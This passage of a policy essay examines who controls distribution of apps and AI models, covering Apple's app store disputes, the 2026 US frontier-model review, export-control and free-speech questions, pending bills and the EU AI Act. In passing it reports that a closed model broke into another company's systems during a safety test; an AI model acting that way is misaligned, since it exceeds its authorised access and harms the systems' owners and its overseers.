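Suppose 80% of the misuse in the earlier example happens through such companies, and all of them withdraw the model on day 3. There would be three incidents by then and about 59 over the remaining 297 days, for a total of about 62 instead of 300. Cooperation among hosts would prevent most of the harm if malicious users did not move elsewhere, but some would switch to a host in another country or to a smaller model that runs at home.

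A cloud company that rents out bare computing power has less control than one that runs the model for its customers. It knows who pays for the chips, but usually can't tell which model the customer is running without inspecting the customer's private work. It can still cut off a customer after a complaint or a police request. Checking the identity of people who rent large numbers of chips would also help investigators, but it would miss people who run small models, which need little computing power.

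Commercial users are easier to hold to a licence because they have assets and reputations to protect. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's licence is close to the permissive MIT licence except for one clause with a threshold of $10 billion. Z.ai can enforce that clause because it can find companies that large and take them to court. Criminals can ignore the licence, and Tse and colleagues note that restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

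Businesses may also be glad to stop using a faulty model. If a published model gave dangerous medical advice, a clinic using it would want to know, and would probably install a corrected version even if no lock forced it to. Model-sharing platforms could help by sending recall notices to everyone who had registered to download the model. The notices would not reach people who gave false contact details or got a copy from someone else.

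Defenders can reduce the harm from everyone else by shortening the 300 days. If they were ready by day 150, the original example would have half as many incidents, however many copies of the model existed. For software, defenders can find and patch flaws before attackers find them, and Z.ai says its models have already found more than 2,400. Biological threats have no equivalent of a software update, but companies that make synthetic DNA can check what customers order, which hinders an attacker who already has the instructions.

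## Who controls the gate and how decisions can be challenged

Anyone who can block dangerous software can also charge for access, hold back a competitor or remove a critic's app. Courts and regulators have spent years trying to separate these uses of Apple's and Google's power. The same problem arose for AI in 2026, when the US government began reviewing frontier models before release.

### Fees, rivals and the security defence

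Apple takes up to 30% of what people spend on digital goods inside iPhone apps, and for years it made developers use its payment system. In August 2020 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, added its own cheaper payment option to the game. Apple removed Fortnite from its store, and Epic sued.

A federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled in 2021 that Epic had not proved Apple was an illegal monopolist. But she found that Apple had broken state law by forbidding developers to tell users about cheaper ways to pay, and ordered it to allow links to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but added a warning screen and charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through them. In April 2025 the judge found that Apple had wilfully violated her order and barred it from charging anything on those purchases. Fortnite returned to American iPhones the next month, almost five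 years after its removal. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but thought a total ban on commissions went too far.

Security was central to Apple's defence. Craig Federighi, its head of software, testified that the Mac, whose owners can install programs from anywhere, had more malware than Apple found acceptable. The judge accepted that distributing apps through a single reviewed channel helps filter out fraud. She also saw an internal message in which an Apple fraud engineer compared app review to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight". She found the store's profit margins extraordinarily high.

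Apple's defence has merit. Many people cannot judge whether a program is safe, and a scammer can talk a victim through the same bypass that an expert wants. People who prefer the store may also have to leave it if their employer or a popular app uses only an outside source. These arguments justify checking apps for malware much better than they justify the payment rules, because Apple can run the same check whoever handles the payment.

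Sometimes the security and commercial reasons for a decision are hard to separate. Apple added its own screen-time controls to the iPhone in 2018. In April 2019, the New York Times reported that Apple had since removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most popular apps that did the same job. Apple replied that the apps used a technology meant for companies to manage employees' phones, and that this could expose children's location and email. The risk was real, but Apple had tolerated it until launching a competing product. Within months, Apple allowed such apps to use the technology again under conditions.

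The Digital Markets Act opened iPhones in the EU to outside stores in 2024. Apple may still take security measures, but it must show that they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Its main measure is iPhone notarisation. In July 2024 Epic publicly complained that Apple had twice refused to notarise its rival store because a button and a label looked too much like the App Store's. Apple approved the store within hours. A second distribution channel gives competitors only limited independence if the owner of the first still checks everything that passes through it.

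### Removal under political pressure

In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app that let people report nearby sightings of US immigration officers. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded the removal because the app put officers at risk. Apple cited safety information from law enforcement. The developer, Joshua Aaron, compared the app to maps that warn drivers of speed traps. That December he sued several officials, accusing them of coercing Apple into suppressing speech.

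The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not threaten it into silencing somebody else. The dispute therefore depends on whether the demand was a threat, which is hard to prove when the company complies the same day. No court had ordered the removal. Because American iPhone owners have no other practical source of apps, Apple's decision stopped new installations of ICEBlock as effectively as a removal for malware would have.

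Critics of Android developer verification fear that Google will acquire similar power over apps it does not distribute. F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of open-source apps, warned in 2025 that the rule could end the project, because it cannot force its contributors to register and cannot register their apps as its own. Developers of apps for dissidents would also have to identify themselves to a company that must obey court orders. The 24-hour procedure for installing unregistered apps partly addresses these objections, since determined users can still get the apps. But small projects will lose many of the people who would have tried their apps on impulse.

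### The order of 2 June

The American review of AI models is based on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

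News reports often described this as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run until the partners get the model, and that the order doesn't limit how long their exclusive access may then last. In principle, the government and a few companies could be the only ones with a model indefinitely. The order also doesn't define "trusted partner".

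Before the process was ready, two White House offices asked OpenAI in late June to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 offline less than two weeks earlier.

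OpenAI agreed. The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users who need them. It called its cooperation the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

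The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after 13 days of limited access.

### The unpublished August framework

The administration finished its framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It previewed the framework to selected companies on 4 August. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

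Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who has access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, infers that this might restrict access even for the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would apply to a company's internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals ignored.

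Open-weight models are exempt, and the framework expressly does not restrict them once they are public. Nolan found that smaller companies disagree about whether this helps them. They avoid a regulatory hurdle, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exemption also means the framework does not cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary process could hardly have covered them anyway, because it relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", as one person familiar with the talks put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

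An example in Tech Policy Press makes the exemption for open-weight models look arbitrary. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, broke into another company's systems during a safety test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would be enough to exempt that version from the review. The usual defence of the exemption is that a ban cannot recall published weights. According to the article, American law can still reach the platforms and cloud companies through which most people get them. Reviewing models before their weights are published would avoid the recall problem. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the review to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

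In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It is to carry out an accord with six companies, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes the accord as nonbinding.

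### Whether this is licensing

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, but a White House official denied this in the same article. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company.

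Critics with very different politics think the denial is a formality. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now in effect sets the standard, chooses the early users and decides when the public gets a model. It concedes that no single step amounts to a licence but argues that the steps together do. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that even the administration does not seem to know what a company would have to do to satisfy it.

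The White House is right as a matter of law. A licensing requirement makes an activity illegal without permission, and OpenAI would have broken no known rule by launching on 26 June. But Anthropic had reportedly declined to delay Fable 5, and the model was offline within three days of its launch, so other companies had good reason to think that refusing could have negative consequences.

We can roughly estimate the size of that threat by comparing days of lost access. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, while OpenAI gave up 13 days of broad access. If OpenAI cared only about lost days and knew a suspension would last 19, it should have agreed only if it thought the chance of one was above 68% (13 divided by 19). But in late June nobody knew when Fable 5 would return. If OpenAI feared a 90-day ban, a 15% chance would have been enough reason to agree. An unpredictable penalty can therefore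 make companies comply even if officials rarely use it.

The evidence covers only two companies in one summer, and OpenAI also had other reasons to want good relations with the government. Even so, the scheme seems to have much of the practical force of a licence without the usual rules. A company denied an ordinary licence can usually find out which requirement it missed and go to court. Under this scheme, there may be no formal decision to challenge, because nobody has officially refused anything.

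### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department made a formal decision about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but its legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the decision letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department used its power to tell a specific company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The provision it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals.

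US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. For a hosted model, the dispute is over what counts as a release, since users get only answers, not the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

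The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means copying much of a model's ability by collecting its answers. If a Chinese laboratory can do this, access to the answers partly gives away the technology. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the compiled program that a computer runs, but the rules still exclude compiled programs from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the rules should treat the similarly laborious copying of a model differently.

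Another theory is that a particular answer could be controlled technology, for instance if it contained information needed to build a controlled weapon. That theory would support a narrow order about certain answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

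Export controls apply more clearly when a foreign employee handles the weights themselves, because the weights are the technology. The case for applying them weakens again once a developer publishes the weights, because the rules contain an exception for widely disseminated software. Export controls therefore fit the private transfer of a weights file much better than either of the two ways the public gets frontier models.

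### Free speech and a licence for weights

A law requiring permission to publish weights would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official approval before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could require approval before a film is shown only if the censor must prove that the film is unprotected, any restraint before a court rules is brief, and the court decides promptly.

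The nearest precedent for software is from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged US export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. An appeals panel held in 1999 that source code can be speech and that the licensing scheme lacked adequate safeguards. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again, so the precedent is suggestive but not binding.

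Lawyers disagree about whether weights resemble source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Another essay on the legal website Lawfare argues that a language model is a model of expressive activity and so has a claim to the strongest free speech protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that a chatbot's opinion is hard to call a message from one person to another, because it may be one that nobody at the company holds, but that some AI laws could still violate free speech.

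Rozenshtein's distinction seems sound for the weights, which are numbers that no one reads for their ideas. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the First Amendment altogether, because a licensing office could refuse a model over the political opinions in its answers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore recommends building free-speech protections into any licence for weights, whether or not weights count as speech. That would also protect the licensing scheme from being struck down years later.

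A mandatory licence would need a new law. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to show clear authority from Congress before they decide questions of vast economic and political importance, and the June order cites no specific statute for its review of models.

### Bills in Congress and the European power

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals for regulating frontier models that Congress had by early December. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and deals mainly with stopping systems already in use.

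| Scheme | Who tests the model | How the government can stop it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August framework | government officials, if the developer submits it | no formal power | in use, unpublished |
| FRONTIER Act | independent verification organisations | it can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | bill |
| MONITOR Act | independent verification organisations | it must approve a model before release | bill |
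| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside the companies | it sets standards and can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous | discussion draft |
| EU AI Act | the developer, and the European Commission if it investigates | it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | in force |

The most important difference is what happens if the regulator does nothing. MONITOR requires approval before release, so an agency that is slow or short of staff keeps a model off the market. If the agency only has a power to block, the model can be released unless the agency acts. A power to block is often safe enough for a hosted model, because the government can still order its withdrawal later. The case for requiring approval is stronger for open weights, because a mistaken release is permanent.

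SAFE AI goes the furthest of the three. It covers models that a company uses only internally, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm outsiders, and would let CAISI limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. It is also the only one with formal backing from both parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider that far too slow, and less than a year passed between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

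Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Enforcement against these providers began on 2 August 2026, according to the training company Enterprise DNA, but models on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a requirement up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

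The European procedure gives a company more protection than the letter Anthropic received in June. The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue and can accept binding commitments from the company instead of issuing an order. It must give its reasons and, except in urgent cases, allow the company at least ten working days to respond. EU courts can review the result. The Act exempts many open models from some paperwork, but not the most capable ones, which it classes as posing a systemic risk. It presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Despite its name, a recall of one of these open models can only stop the developer from distributing it further.

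### Safeguards for the people being judged

Published criteria matter most, because a developer can build to a standard only if it knows what the standard is. The government should publish which abilities count, what score brings a model under review, and who qualifies as a trusted partner. It has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on them and they might help attackers. Secrecy about the review framework itself favours the large companies that have read it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

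A deadline should come with a rule for what happens when it passes. The 30 days in the June order lead to a second stage with no end date, so a company still can't know when it can sell its product. A better rule would allow release on day 31 unless the reviewer had found in writing that the product was dangerous, and would require a judge's consent for a longer delay. This follows the logic of *Freedman* because the government would have to justify its restriction. Congress might reasonably allow more time for open weights, where an error can't be undone, but it should still set a limit.

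Giving a company reasons lets it fix the problem, as many developers do once Apple tells them which guideline their app broke. The June letter to Anthropic gave no such details. If the details are classified, the government can still share them with company staff who have security clearance and with a judge in private. The public needs at least a summary, partly so reporters and legislators can notice if one company keeps getting easier treatment than another.

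An appeal has to go to someone other than the person who made the decision, but Apple's App Review Board is part of Apple. The EU's Digital Services Act lets developers take a removal to a certified outside dispute body, although the body's decisions do not bind the store. Speed matters as much as independence. Epic won part of its case within 13 months of Fortnite's removal, but the game took almost five years to return to American iPhones, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before then. The AI Kill Switch Act's five-day limit for reconsidering an order is closer to what AI developers need, though the order stands if the government does not respond in time.

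Independence from commercial rivals is the hardest safeguard to arrange, because most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that sell them. Three leading developers commented on the draft framework, while smaller ones were left guessing about it. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic also circulated its own draft of a federal AI law, which he considers much weaker than the original FRONTIER bill. The six companies in the accord will hire their own auditors, who may not want to risk losing a client. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards.

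Self-regulation can work under supervision. FINRA regulates American stockbrokers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI equivalent would need similar oversight. It should also bar companies from judging a rival's model and pay auditors from a common fund, so that they aren't paid by the company they audit.

The reviewer needs distance from politicians too. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly making one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election, or delaying a model when his family has invested in a competitor. The public text of the June order doesn't rule out either hypothetical. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned". An agency can also come under political pressure,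 so Congress would need to protect its officials from dismissal over individual decisions, but the courts have been narrowing Congress's freedom to do that.

Most of these safeguards help developers whose models the government has wrongly held back. People harmed by a model that the government wrongly approved also need a way to object. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, a coalition asks for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards. Under SAFE AI's liability rule, victims could also sue the developer without first persuading the regulator that it had made a mistake.
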